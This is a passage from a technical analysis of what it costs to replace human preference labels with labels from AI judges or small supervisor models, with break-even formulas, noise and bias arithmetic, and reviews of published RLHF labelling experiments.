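When tokens get cheaper, how much developers save on preference labels depends on how many tokens they use per label. Lee and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues both priced labels for summaries of Reddit posts. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Qwen-3-32B in 2026, the price per token fell about 100-fold, but the price of a label fell only threefold, from $0.057 to $0.019. Qwen-3-32B wrote 676 tokens per vote instead of 61 and voted 32 times per label instead of twice. Because the two judges are different models, the quality of their labels may also differ. But a developer who had kept to two votes and short reasoning would have kept nearly all of the saving from cheaper tokens.

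### Scoring every response during training

The supervising model has more work to do when it scores each response the supervised model writes during training than when it labels a dataset once. Lee and colleagues point out that the judge can be large without becoming too expensive if it labels the dataset only once, but they switched to their smallest model for scoring during training.

They did not price this step, but the operation formula gives an estimate:

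judge's share = (judge's parameters × tokens it processes) ÷ (supervised model's parameters × tokens it processes)

The share is the cost of judging a response as a fraction of the cost of generating it. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and a response has 500, so the supervised model processes 700. The judge reads the same 700 tokens plus 300 tokens of instructions, and may write 400 tokens of reasoning. The shares below are for a judge that stays at 8 billion parameters.

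| Supervised model | Score only | Score with reasoning | Reasoning and 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 143% | 200% | 6,400% |
| 80 billion | 14% | 20% | 640% |
| 800 billion | 1.4% | 2% | 64% |

Running a judge the same size as the supervised model costs more than generating the response it scores, because the judge also has to read the instructions. If the supervised model is 100 times the judge's size, judging adds between 1% and 2% to the cost of the response, unless the developer asks for many votes.

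This advantage is smaller when the supervised model is a mixture-of-experts model. The one Hakimi and colleagues used has 122 billion parameters, but only 10 billion are active for each token. Judging its response with an 8-billion-parameter model would take 14% more operations than generating the response, even without reasoning. Developers should therefore compare active parameters rather than the totals in the models' names.

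The table also overstates the judge's share because a judge that only gives a score mostly processes input, which chips do faster than they generate text. It leaves out the computation needed to train on the response, too. Updating all of a model's parameters takes about six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as generating the text, so the judge's share of generation and training together is about a quarter of the figure in the table.

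Scoring with a supervising model costs little money. At $0.00031 per judgment, one pass through the 31,000 prompts that InstructGPT used for reinforcement learning costs about $10. A person would need 500 hours or more for the same pass, which would cost over $10,000 at $20 an hour. Lee and colleagues trained for eight passes, which would cost $77 with the model. Algorithms that sample several responses to each prompt multiply this cost further.

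### Fixed costs

Seed labels are often the largest fixed cost of a small supervising model. The smallest set that Tao and Li used had about 6,250 pairs, and the largest had about 50,000. At $1.57 per label, the price in the earlier crowdworker example, these sets would cost about $9,800 and $78,500.

Training itself costs little. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples by training only a small set of added parameters, which took about an hour on a chip that rented for $1.75 an hour. They give the cost as $0.00001 per example, but $1.75 divided by 10,000 is $0.000175, 17.5 times as much. A preference pair would cost somewhat more to train on than one of their examples because it contains two responses.

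The correction makes no difference when people supply the labels. It matters more for model labels, which Raghavendra and colleagues put at between $0.001 and $0.01 each. A $0.001 label costs about six times as much as training on it, rather than the 100 times implied by the printed figure. A single vote by Qwen-3-32B costs $0.00031, and training on it costs more than half as much, so a developer using such cheap labels can't leave training out of the budget.

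Raghavendra and colleagues also report that the commercial model GPT-4o, which labelled data for their much smaller models, cost $0.0011 per preference label in February 2025. At the $2.50 per million tokens they quote, this pays for 440 tokens. The scoring instructions they print appear to be longer than that, and GPT-4o had to score each response separately. The true price was probably higher, unless they received a discount.

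Audit labels are necessary for any supervising model. If a judge agrees with people about 75% of the time, a developer needs roughly 800 pairs to measure that rate to within 3 percentage points. Banerjee and colleagues used 50 pairs per task, which leaves a margin of about 12 points. If two annotators label each of the 800 pairs and a third settles disagreements, the audit costs about $2,900 at crowdworker prices. In Hakimi and colleagues' project, the 1,200 comments in the test set accounted for more than half of all human judgments. Labeling them cost about $220, nearly eight times as much as the model labels.

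Designing the prompt takes staff time and more human labels. Lee and colleagues compared 11 prompts on summarization, using 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task that people had already labelled. At their price of $0.06 per label, testing each prompt would cost about $200. Hakimi and colleagues rewrote their question after a pilot in which ten annotators rarely agreed, and left the pilot out of their cost comparison. They gave the model the same guidelines as the annotators, so both methods benefited from this work.

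Renting hardware for the judge costs money even when the judge is idle. An A100 at $2.79 an hour costs about $2,000 a month, and if the judge is busy for only a tenth of that time, each label costs ten times what the formula gives. Paying a hosting company per token avoids the cost of idle time when the judge is used only occasionally. During reinforcement learning, the judge has to be available throughout, and if it is slow, the more expensive chips that train the supervised model sit idle.

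The next table totals these costs for 100,000 labels. It assumes 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, two votes per pair for the prompted judge, and use of a hosting company or short-term rental to avoid paying for idle chips.

| | Prompted judge, 32 billion parameters | Trained supervisor, 125 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Seed labels (6,250) | none | $9,800 |
| Training run | none | under $10 |
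| Staff time | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Audit labels (800 pairs) | $2,900 | $2,900 |
| Labelling 100,000 pairs | $62 | $2 |
| Total | about $7,000 | about $16,700 |
| Per label | $0.07 | $0.17 |

A developer with no annotators would have to recruit and train some for either option, which cost $10,400 in the earlier example. The small supervisor costs far less to run, but at this volume that saves only $60, while its seed labels cost $9,800. In both columns, labelling accounts for less than 1% of the total, and nearly all the rest pays for people's time.

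## How to find the break-even point when labels differ in quality

A price per label counts a wrong label the same as a right one. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers and local students labeled "they" as singular or plural, and which group was cheaper depended on the measure. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and students $68.75. But the researchers paid all the crowdworkers and kept only some workers' answers, which raised the crowdworkers' price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Per 100 correct answers, the crowdworkers were cheaper again, at $59.82 against $85.13 for the students.

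Dividing the price per example by the price per correct answer gives an accuracy of about 69% for the crowdworkers and 81% for the students. The price per correct answer includes the money wasted on wrong answers but not the harm they do in training, where a wrong label pushes the model in the wrong direction and cancels out a right one.

### How many noisy labels equal a perfect one

Suppose a labeller is right with probability p and makes mistakes at random, independently from one pair to the next. If p is 80%, then 80 of every 100 labels push the model the right way and 20 push it the wrong way, which leaves a net push of 60. The net push per label is 2p − 1. The random variation in the total grows only with the square root of the number of labels, so the signal stands out from the noise in proportion to (2p − 1) × √(number of labels). Keeping that quantity constant gives

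labels needed to match one perfect label ≈ 1 / (2p − 1)²

| Labeller is right | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 2.8 |
| 70% | 6.3 |
| 60% | 25 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

If the pronoun task had only two possible answers, the equivalent of one perfect label cost about $2.99 from the crowdworkers and $1.82 from the students. The students were better value, although they cost more per label and per correct label.

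Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same relationship for preference labels. They assumed that chance reverses each label with probability ε, a standard assumption in work on learning from noisy labels. For a simplified class of policies, they proved that the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

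where d is the number of parameters the policy adjusts and n the number of labels. Since ε is 1 − p, the term 1 − 2ε is the same as 2p − 1, and n has to grow with 1/(2p − 1)² to keep the bound where it was. The result is an upper limit and doesn't predict how a particular model will turn out. It also requires a modified training loss, which subtracts a share of the opposite label from each recorded one so that the reversals cancel out on average.

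Ordinary DPO has no such correction. *ROPO* (2024) works out what it learns from randomly reversed labels, given unlimited data:

learned probability = true probability + (1 − 2 × true probability) × ε

If response A should beat response B 90% of the time and 10% of the labels are reversed at random, the model learns that A wins 82% of the time. Random reversals pull every preference towards 50%, but they don't change which response is preferred as long as the reversal rate, ε, is below one half.

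Deliberately reversing a fraction ε of the labels multiplies a dataset's value by (1 − 2ε)², however noisy the labels already were. Reversing 10% leaves 64% of the value, and reversing 30% leaves 16%. Experiments agree that reversing labels does damage but differ on how much. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that every training method got worse and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found four preference datasets "extremely noise invariant", because noise made the reward models less certain without reversing their predictions. Those datasets may have had more labels than the reward models needed, in which case losing most of their value would barely affect the results.

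### From agreement rates to effective cost

Developers rarely know p for preference labels, but they can measure how often a model agrees with people and how often people agree with one another. If errors are independent, two labellers with accuracies p and q agree at a rate for which

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

Two people who agree 75% of the time must therefore each be right about 85% of the time. Applying the same equation to a model and a person, and then dividing, removes the unknown accuracies:

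k = [(2 × human–human agreement − 1) / (2 × model–human agreement − 1)]²

If k model labels are worth one human label, the effective cost of replacing a human label with model labels is k times the price of one model label.

The table below gives k for the three labellers that Lee and colleagues compared on summarization, where the supervised model was PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

| Labeller | Relation to supervised model | Agreement with people | k if people agree 75% | k if people agree 85% |
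|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | larger | 78.0% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| PaLM 2 Small | larger | 73.8% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | equal | 62.7% | 3.9 | 7.6 |

The ratio of labels needed from two labellers doesn't depend on how often people agree. A developer needs almost five times as many labels from the Extra-Small model as from the Large one, so the smaller model is cheaper overall only if each label costs less than about a fifth as much. At the July 2026 prices above, an 8-billion-parameter judge cost about a seventh as much per vote as a 32-billion-parameter one, so it would be cheaper overall if the gap in agreement were the same.

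The 75% column overstates the value of the models' labels compared with human labels. The figure is the midpoint of the 73–77% range that Lee and colleagues cite for agreement between people, which covers both easy and hard pairs. They scored the models only on pairs where the human annotator was confident, meaning the rating was at either end of a nine-point scale, and people also agree more on those pairs. If people agree on 85% of them, as the best labellers did on the easiest pairs in the same dataset, a label from any of the three models is worth less than a human label.

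Lee and colleagues' reward models also cast doubt on the figure of 0.8, which implies that each model label is worth more than a human one. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on the Large model's labels for the same summaries. The one trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the other. On helpfulness the gap was wider, at 76.0% against 67.8%. However, a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to the quality of the policy it produces, and people liked the two summarization policies equally. For the Large model, a k of 1 to 2 fits the evidence better than 0.8.

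### The break-even formula

Suppose a developer needs as much information as N human labels would provide. Buying from people costs N times the human price. Using a model costs a fixed amount, plus k × N times the model price. The two totals are equal when

break-even N = fixed cost ÷ (human price − k × model price)

Take a fixed cost of $8,900, made up of $4,000 for staff time, $2,900 for audit labels and $2,000 for further human labels to choose between prompts. Banerjee and colleagues provide the prices, $1.30 for a human label and $0.0102 for a model label. With the Extra-Small model's k of 3.9,

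8,900 ÷ (1.30 − 3.9 × 0.0102) = about 7,060

Human annotators are cheaper when the developer needs fewer than 7,060 human labels. For 50,000 human labels, annotators would cost $65,000. Using the model instead would cost about $10,900, even though the developer would need 195,000 model labels to match them.

| Input changed, others as above | Break-even in human labels |
|---|---|
| None | 7,060 |
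| Fixed cost of $16,700, as for the small trained supervisor | 13,250 |
| Human price of $0.40, as for one comparison in a longer conversation | 24,700 |
| Human price of $26.14, as for a doctor | 340 |
| Model price of $0.0005, with one vote per pair | 6,860 |
| Model price of $0.06, as for GPT-4 in 2023 | 8,350 |
| k of 0.8 | 6,890 |
| k of 7.6 | 7,280 |

The break-even point depends mostly on the fixed cost and the price of human labels. A 120-fold difference in the model price moves it by only about a fifth, so a developer gains little from looking for the cheapest judge.

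The figure for doctors is too low because the fixed cost also includes human labels. If doctors supply the labels for auditing and for choosing prompts, those labels cost about 17 times as much. This raises the fixed cost to about $86,000 and the break-even point to about 3,300 labels.

When k is above 1, the developer also needs more prompts and response pairs. Asking the same judge about the same pair again is a poor substitute, because it usually gives the same answer. In Banerjee and colleagues' project this hardly mattered, because each new pair cost only about $0.00015, which the $0.0102 already includes. Real users' questions or responses from an expensive model cost more. If the two prices above paid only for judging, and each prompt with its two responses cost a further c, the formula would become

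break-even N = fixed cost ÷ (human price − k × model price − (k − 1) × c)

The break-even point rises to about 7,590 when c is $0.03 and to about 16,600 when c is $0.25. If c is above $0.43, the model never becomes cheaper, because the 2.9 extra pairs needed to replace each human label cost more than paying a person for that label.

By the formula, even a judge that agrees with people only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip, can be worth using. Its k is 69, so it is worth using for anyone who needs more than about 15,000 human labels, which at that threshold means buying just over a million labels from the judge. This holds only if the judge's mistakes are random.

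### When mistakes cluster on some pairs

Labellers are more accurate on some pairs than on others, but the noise formula gives every pair the same chance of a mistake. A developer who can tell which pairs are labelled more accurately gets more from the same labels. Suppose a supervisor is right on 95% of one half of the pairs and 55% of the other, or 75% overall. If the developer trains on all the labels equally, 100 of them are worth 25 perfect ones. If the developer discards the worse half, the remaining 50 are worth about 40 perfect ones.

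The Extra-Small PaLM 2 model may be a case of this. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, it chose the same position both times on 56% of the pairs, so its choice depended on the order. If its labels on those pairs were no better than coin flips, its labels on the rest must have matched people's about 79% of the time. Keeping only those other pairs would reduce the number of pairs needed per human label from 3.9 to 1.7. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the pairs on which the model chose the same summary in both orders are probably easier for people too.

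Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found the same effect with supervisors smaller than the supervised model. They trained models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on human seed labels, then used them to label for models with 1.3 billion and 7 billion. Training on only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence worked better than training on human labels for all the pairs, though a separate reward model judged the results and each figure comes from a single run. Their full method keeps every pair and gives it the weight

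2 × (supervisor's probability for its chosen response − 0.5)

This is the 2p − 1 factor from the noise formula, computed using the supervisor's own estimate of p. The weighting therefore helps only to the extent that this estimate is reliable, and it gives more influence to a supervisor that is confidently wrong.

### Why more labels do not remove a systematic error

A judge needs to be right more than half the time on each kind of pair that the supervised model can distinguish. For example, if it is right on 60% of the pairs in which the shorter response is better, thousands of its labels will still provide clear evidence that short answers can win. If it is right on only 40% of them, that many labels will clearly but wrongly indicate that short answers lose, and buying more reinforces the supervised model's error. The judge's overall rate of agreement with people may be the same in both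 cases.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for linear regression in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. In their setting, a labeller is slightly wrong on half of the examples, always in the same way. Even with unlimited labels and further training on a small correct dataset, the model still has an error proportional to the square of the labeller's mistake.

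Driss and colleagues also compared 45,000 human preference labels with 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash, a model much larger than the 500-million-parameter reward model they trained. The reward model did better with the human labels. Random errors alone could explain this result if one human label were worth more than 2.4 Gemini labels. But when they learned a separate weight for each label from a small trusted dataset, the reward model's performance with Gemini labels came much closer to its performance with human labels, which suggests that the harmful labels were concentrated among certain kinds of pairs.

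### Position, length and familiar style

Position bias is the easiest known bias to deal with. When the PaLM 2 Large model's choice depended on the order, it picked the first summary 94% of the time, while the Extra-Small model picked the second 99% of the time. If the developer shuffles the order, a preference for one position is unrelated to the content of the responses, so it acts as random noise that the developer can offset by collecting more labels. The bias becomes a systematic error if, for example, the developer always lists the newer model's response second.

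Newer judges have the same weakness. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five commercial models judge 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. The judges changed their verdict on 11% to 22% of the pairs when the order of the responses changed.

Shuffling the responses doesn't correct a bias toward length, because a response is just as long in any position. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) found that both its simulated annotators and its human annotators preferred longer answers and answers with lists, so a judge with this bias can score well in an audit against human labels.

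Judges also tend to favour text like their own. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two small Llama models preferred their own summaries and rated model-written summaries above human ones. Fine-tuning reduced both tendencies, and human data reduced them most. Fine-tuning a small supervisor on seed labels may therefore reduce this bias as well as raise its agreement rate. The pattern is less consistent among commercial judges. Han and Kim found that three of the five they tested favoured systems from their own provider more than voters did, but Claude Haiku 4.5 disfavoured its own provider's systems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's.

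Combining several judges, a common remedy for labeling errors, helps only if the judges make different errors. In Han and Kim's data, three judges from different providers all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of that excess is probably noise in the votes, since each pair had only one. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests judges on responses containing advertisements. A majority vote of eight judges scored 47.87 in one comparison and 50.43 in another, almost the same as the best single judge (48.14 and 50.32). An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences scored 50.54 and 55.76.

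### Are people noisy and models biased?

If Lambert's rule of thumb about noise and bias is right, the break-even formula favours models too much at high volumes. Han and Kim's data allow a fairly direct test. For 23 pairs of systems on which voters had a clear favourite, Han and Kim measured how many judgments it took to identify that favourite reliably. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed only 25 judgments on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human voters needed 50 or more on eight pairs, so people were noisier than these two models.

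The other three judges also fit the rule. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed to identify the voters' favourite on six pairs of systems, Claude Opus 5.5 on eight and GPT-6 Luna on sixteen. Han and Kim connect this to a theoretical result by Dorner and others that a judge's bias, not its noise, limits how much additional verdicts can help.

But Haiku and Flash-Lite were low in both noise and bias, with one wrong conclusion each. Bias evidently varies a great deal between models, and size doesn't predict it. Haiku's judgments were closer to the Arena voters' than those of Opus and Sonnet, the larger models from the same company. That goes against the trend in Lee and colleagues' results, although a model can agree with the voters and still be wrong.

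The part of the rule about human labels is weaker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists common errors in preference data that are systematic, such as preferring longer answers and fluent but wrong ones. Lambert himself warns that people reward flattery and certain formatting habits, and can give too much weight to the opening words of a response. More human labels will not remove these errors either.

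Nearly all the evidence that people are less biased than models also uses human judgments as the standard. When a model judge and an annotator both prefer the longer of two answers, the agreement rate counts the judge as correct. The rule is therefore safest for developers who want to match people's choices. If the goal is factual accuracy, a model that checks facts could be less biased than an annotator, who can be fooled by a fluent mistake.

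### The break-even point with a quality ceiling

A systematic error can be added to the calculation. With human labels, the squared error of the trained model shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With model labels it shrinks too, but only down to a floor set by the supervisor's bias. Let C be the number of human labels at which the human-trained model reaches that floor. If the human labels have no bias of their own, the number of model labels needed to match N human ones is

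k × N / (1 − N/C)

When N is small compared with C, this is almost the same as k × N. As N approaches C, it grows without limit. The table uses the earlier prices and k of 3.9, with an assumed C of 20,000.

| Human labels to match | Model labels needed | Cost with people | Cost with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 26,000 | $6,500 | $9,200 |
| 10,000 | 78,000 | $13,000 | $9,700 |
| 15,000 | 234,000 | $19,500 | $11,300 |
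| 19,000 | 1,482,000 | $24,700 | $24,000 |
| 20,000 or more | no number is enough | $26,000 or more | – |

There are now two break-even points. The model is cheaper between about 7,200 and 19,000 human labels, and human annotators are the better choice below and above that range. The second point matters more to a developer who wants the best possible model. Even if model labels cost a tenth as much, that point would rise only from about 19,000 to 19,900.

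C is hard to know in advance, but a developer can estimate it by training on growing batches of model labels and noting when people stop seeing improvement in the results. For example, Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness models made most of their gains from the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data, with a supervisor larger than the models it trained. C also falls if the supervisor makes more mistakes as the supervised model improves.

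Audit labels can give an earlier warning if the developer looks at more than the overall agreement rate. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 60% of the audited pairs. A judge that agrees with them on 90% of those pairs and 45% of the others has an overall agreement rate of 72%. If people agree with one another 75% of the time, the judge's k is only 1.3, which looks favorable. But the judge does worse than chance on pairs where people prefer the shorter response. An audit of 800 pairs would contain about 320 of these, enough to measure the judge's 45% agreement rate on them to within 5 or 6 percentage points.

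## Experiments that replaced human labels with model labels

The break-even formula estimates how much a model learns from a label based on how often the labeller agrees with people. Training experiments measure this more directly. A researcher trains one model on human labels and another on model labels, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two models' responses. The studies in the table approximate this design but differ in what they held constant.

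| Study | Supervisor and supervised model | Supervisor's relative size | Kept equal | Who scored the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, main experiment | PaLM 2 Large for Extra-Small | larger | pairs | people |
| Lee and colleagues, further experiment | PaLM 2 Extra-Small for Extra-Small | equal | pairs | people |
| Tao and Li | 125 million parameters for 1.3 to 13 billion | smaller | pairs | reward models and GPT-4 |
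| Afzali and colleagues | 125 or 500 million for 1.3 to 14 billion | smaller | pairs | reward models |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 32 billion for 7 to 8 billion | larger | money | an LLM judge |

### Larger and equal supervisors

Lee and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 with models that are now several generations old, but the experiments are still useful because people judged the results. They started with pairs that people had already labelled, about 92,000 for summarization and more than 40,000 each for helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2 Large's labels for the same pairs, then used each to train an Extra-Small policy with reinforcement learning. The baseline for summaries was an Extra-Small model trained to imitate human-written summaries, without any preference labels.

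Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on model labels to the baseline's 71% of the time, and preferred those from the policy trained on human labels to the baseline's 73% of the time. On helpfulness, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two policies directly, they had no clear favourite on either task. On harmlessness, raters judged each response separately and found 88% of responses harmless for the policy trained on model labels, 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline.

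Part of the trained policies' lead over the baseline came from length. Their summaries were about 160 characters long, compared with 132 for the baseline, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. When Lee and colleagues estimated the results for summaries of equal length, the win rates fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%. This removed more than half of the lead over the baseline, but the gap between the two kinds of label stayed at about two percentage points.

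With an Extra-Small supervisor, equal in size to the policy, people preferred the trained policy to the baseline 68% of the time. This was not significantly different from the 71% with the larger supervisor, and after the length correction both rates were 59%. The similarity is surprising because, by the noise formula, an Extra-Small label carries only about a fifth as much information as a Large one. One possible reason is that 92,000 pairs were more than the reward model needed. Another is that each label averaged the supervisor's answers over both orders of the summaries. When the Extra-Small model chose by position, its two answers favored opposite summaries and averaged to nearly 50–50, which barely affects a reward model.

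Lee and colleagues got their best summarization result without a reward model, by having the Extra-Small model rate each response directly during reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 74% of the time, or 65% after correcting for length. On helpfulness, the win rate was 66% even though the supervisor was the same model as the starting policy, so a developer doesn't always need a larger model to improve a policy.

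The human-label results also involved some model judgments. To choose the final version of each policy, the team took four versions with high reward scores, had a language model compare their responses with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples themselves.

### A supervisor with a hundredth of the parameters

Tao and Li tested much smaller supervisors. They worked mainly with Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and with OPT, an open family of models from 2022. They divided the pairs into seed pairs, which kept their human labels, and remaining pairs. Their procedure has five steps:

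1. Fine-tune the small model to imitate the responses that people chose in the seed pairs, and keep a frozen copy.
2. Train the small model further on the seed labels with DPO.
3. Compute the DPO score of each response in the remaining pairs, with the frozen copy as the starting model. The response with the higher score wins.
4. Fine-tune the large model to imitate the winning responses.
5. Train the large model with DPO on the small model's labels.

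For comparison, they repeated the last two steps with the original human labels on the same remaining pairs. A separate reward model then scored the responses of both large models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored about 2.2 before any training, 4.63 with human labels and 4.84 with labels from the 125-million-parameter model. Mistral-7B, a newer 7-billion-parameter model, scored 7.19 with human labels and 7.90 with the small model's labels. The small model's labels roughly matched or beat human labels at every size up to 13 billion parameters, and also did well on summaries of Reddit posts.

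Tao and Li trained supervisors with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters in the same way, and the 1.3-billion-parameter student model learned about equally well from each.

The paper also claims that weak supervisors can outperform people, but the evidence for this is weaker, and the results show a rough tie. Across five more random splits of the data, the 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 4.81 with the small model's labels and 4.67 with human labels. The reported variances imply that single runs typically differed from these averages by about 0.35, more than twice the difference between them. When GPT-4 compared the responses, each model trained on the small model's labels won close to half the time, but with only 100 prompts per comparison, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With GPT-Neo, a different 125-million-parameter supervisor, the score was 4.55, slightly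 below the human result.

### Why labels that often disagreed with people still worked

The small model agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of the pairs. That sounds close to guessing, but Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. If that is a fair estimate of how often people agree on these pairs, the formula for k gives

k = [(2 × 0.63 − 1) ÷ (2 × 0.606 − 1)]² = about 1.5

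One human label is worth only about one and a half labels from the small model, so a tie is not surprising with tens of thousands of pairs. The small model did well partly because the human labels it was compared with were weak, and carefully trained annotators would produce better ones.

The small model's disagreements with people were also less harmful than random mistakes. Tao and Li tested this by randomly reversing 39.4% of the human labels, so that they matched the original labels 60.6% of the time, as the small model's labels did. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 3.91 with these labels and 4.84 with the small model's. The difference also shows that their scoring method can detect bad labels, so the tie between the small model's labels and human labels is not simply due to an insensitive method.

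The difference arises because the small model's labels mostly differed from the human labels on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm. Where the labels matched, the reward model scored the chosen response 2.27 points higher than the rejected one on average. Where they differed, it scored the human choice only 0.36 points higher on average, and in 44.3% of these pairs it scored the small model's choice higher.

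But a reward model's scores can't show whether the annotator or the small model was right. In one pair, a user asked which vegetables are healthiest. The annotator chose a reply that asked which health benefits the user meant, while the small model chose a reply that listed kale, broccoli and other vegetables. The reward model scored the list at 6.82 and the question at 3.25. Some users would want the list and others the question. If the reward model and the small model are both biased towards direct answers, the scores will favour the small model's labels regardless of what users want.

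### Weighting labels by confidence

Afzali and colleagues also split the data into seed pairs and remaining pairs, but they changed how the small model labels and how the large model learns. Instead of using DPO, they trained the small model as a reward model on the seed labels. It then scored both responses in each remaining pair and labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred.

Each label's weight increased with the gap between the two scores, following the formula given earlier. A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, a gap of 1 gives 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. In the last step, the large model trained on all the labels, with each pair's loss multiplied by its weight.

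Training the small model as a reward model made it more accurate and halved the training time. Averaged over two model families, it agreed with people on 64.8% of the dialogue pairs, compared with 54.9% for Afzali and colleagues' version of Tao and Li's method.

Each large model was evaluated by how often a separate reward model scored its response above that of its starting model, which had only learned to imitate the chosen responses. The next table shows the results on Anthropic's dialogue data for a 500-million-parameter supervisor and larger models from the same family, Qwen2.5. The supervisor had learned from human labels on 30% of the pairs.

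| Supervised model | Human labels | Small model's weighted labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 53.4% | 63.3% | +9.9 |
| 3 billion | 66.0% | 73.3% | +7.3 |
| 7 billion | 71.1% | 75.2% | +4.1 |
| 14 billion | 78.8% | 80.6% | +1.8 |

The small model's advantage shrank steadily as the supervised model grew, and the same happened on summaries. The pattern was less regular in the OPT family. An advantage measured on a small supervised model may not carry over to a much larger one.

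### How far to trust the confidence results

The results of Afzali and colleagues' single runs seem to vary a lot. One table gives a score of 71.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on human dialogue labels, while another gives 61.8% for what appears to be the same experiment. For the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the two scores are 71.5% and 64.4%. The paper doesn't explain these differences, which are larger than most of the gains it reports.

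The inconsistency affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that weighting all the labels works better than keeping only the most confident ones. With the 7-billion-parameter model, weighting scored 75.2% on dialogue and keeping the top 30% scored 71.3%, but the second score comes from the set of results with the lower human baseline. Relative to their own baselines, weighting gained 4.1 points and keeping the top 30% gained 9.5. The experiments don't show which method is better, although weighting has the practical advantage of not requiring a cutoff.

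The paper claims that seed labels on 20% of the pairs produced a better model than human labels on all of them, with scores of 70.3% and 69.7%. With at most 3,805 test prompts, chance could move either score by about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs.

Afzali and colleagues also report an average relative gain of 5%, or about 3 percentage points, over human labels for their 13- and 14-billion-parameter models. One of the three datasets behind this average, UltraFeedback, contains preferences from GPT-4, so the "Human" column doesn't refer to human labels for that dataset.

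In a replication of Tao and Li's method, the 125-million-parameter supervisor agreed with people on only 52.1% of dialogue pairs. By the noise formula, it would take almost 40 such labels to match one human label. Yet a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the replication's labels scored 56.7%, almost the same as the 56.9% with human labels. The 52.1% may understate the quality of the labels, because the accuracy test seems to have compared the raw probabilities of the two responses without dividing by those of the frozen copy. The scoring method may also have hidden the benefit of good labels, because each trained model competed against its own starting model. A starting model that imitates responses chosen by people is probably harder to beat than one that imitates nearly random choices.

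### What the seed labels cost

Confidence weighting saves money only on the pairs that people don't label. Afzali and colleagues give 34,000 pairs as an example of 20% of Anthropic's dataset, which implies about 170,000 pairs in total. At $1.30 per human label, the price that Banerjee and colleagues use, the costs are

34,000 × $1.30 = $44,200 for the seed labels

170,000 × $1.30 = $221,000 for labels on every pair

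The saving is 80%. Training the small model and labelling the other 136,000 pairs add only a few dollars, so human labels remain the main expense.

The experiments used fewer labels than this because the team removed long conversations, which left 70,781 pairs. The next table shows how often the 125-million-parameter supervisor agreed with people after training on different shares of these pairs.

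| Share of pairs | Seed labels | Cost at $1.30 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,100 | $9,200 | 56.7% |
| 20% | 14,200 | $18,400 | 60.2% |
| 30% | 21,200 | $27,600 | 61.9% |
| 40% | 28,300 | $36,800 | 62.6% |
| 50% | 35,400 | $46,000 | 62.2% |

Going from 10% to 20% cost $9,200 and raised agreement by 3.5 points, while going from 20% to 50% cost three times as much and raised it by another 2 points.

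The supervisor's accuracy depends on the number of seed labels, not their share of the dataset. If 14,200 are enough, a developer with 170,000 similar pairs can stop there and save about 92% instead of 80%. A developer with 20,000 pairs would still need most of the 14,200 and would save at most $7,600, before paying about $2,900 for audit labels. Small supervisors are therefore most attractive when the dataset is large or when the developer can reuse one supervisor for many batches of similar pairs.

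Seed labels can also be free. Anthropic's dataset is public, so a developer who wants the same kind of helpfulness and harmlessness can train a supervisor on it. The supervisor will reproduce the preferences of Anthropic's crowdworkers, including their mistakes.

### Equal money instead of equal numbers

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and model labels at equal budgets, which accounts for the main advantage of model labels, their price, as a comparison at equal numbers of labels would not. They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on data costing between $100 and $1,000, and added a $13,000 level for human data only. For $1,000, they got 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 model-made helpfulness pairs. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it with DPO. They ran every combination twice, with different samples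 of data, and the two runs gave similar curves.

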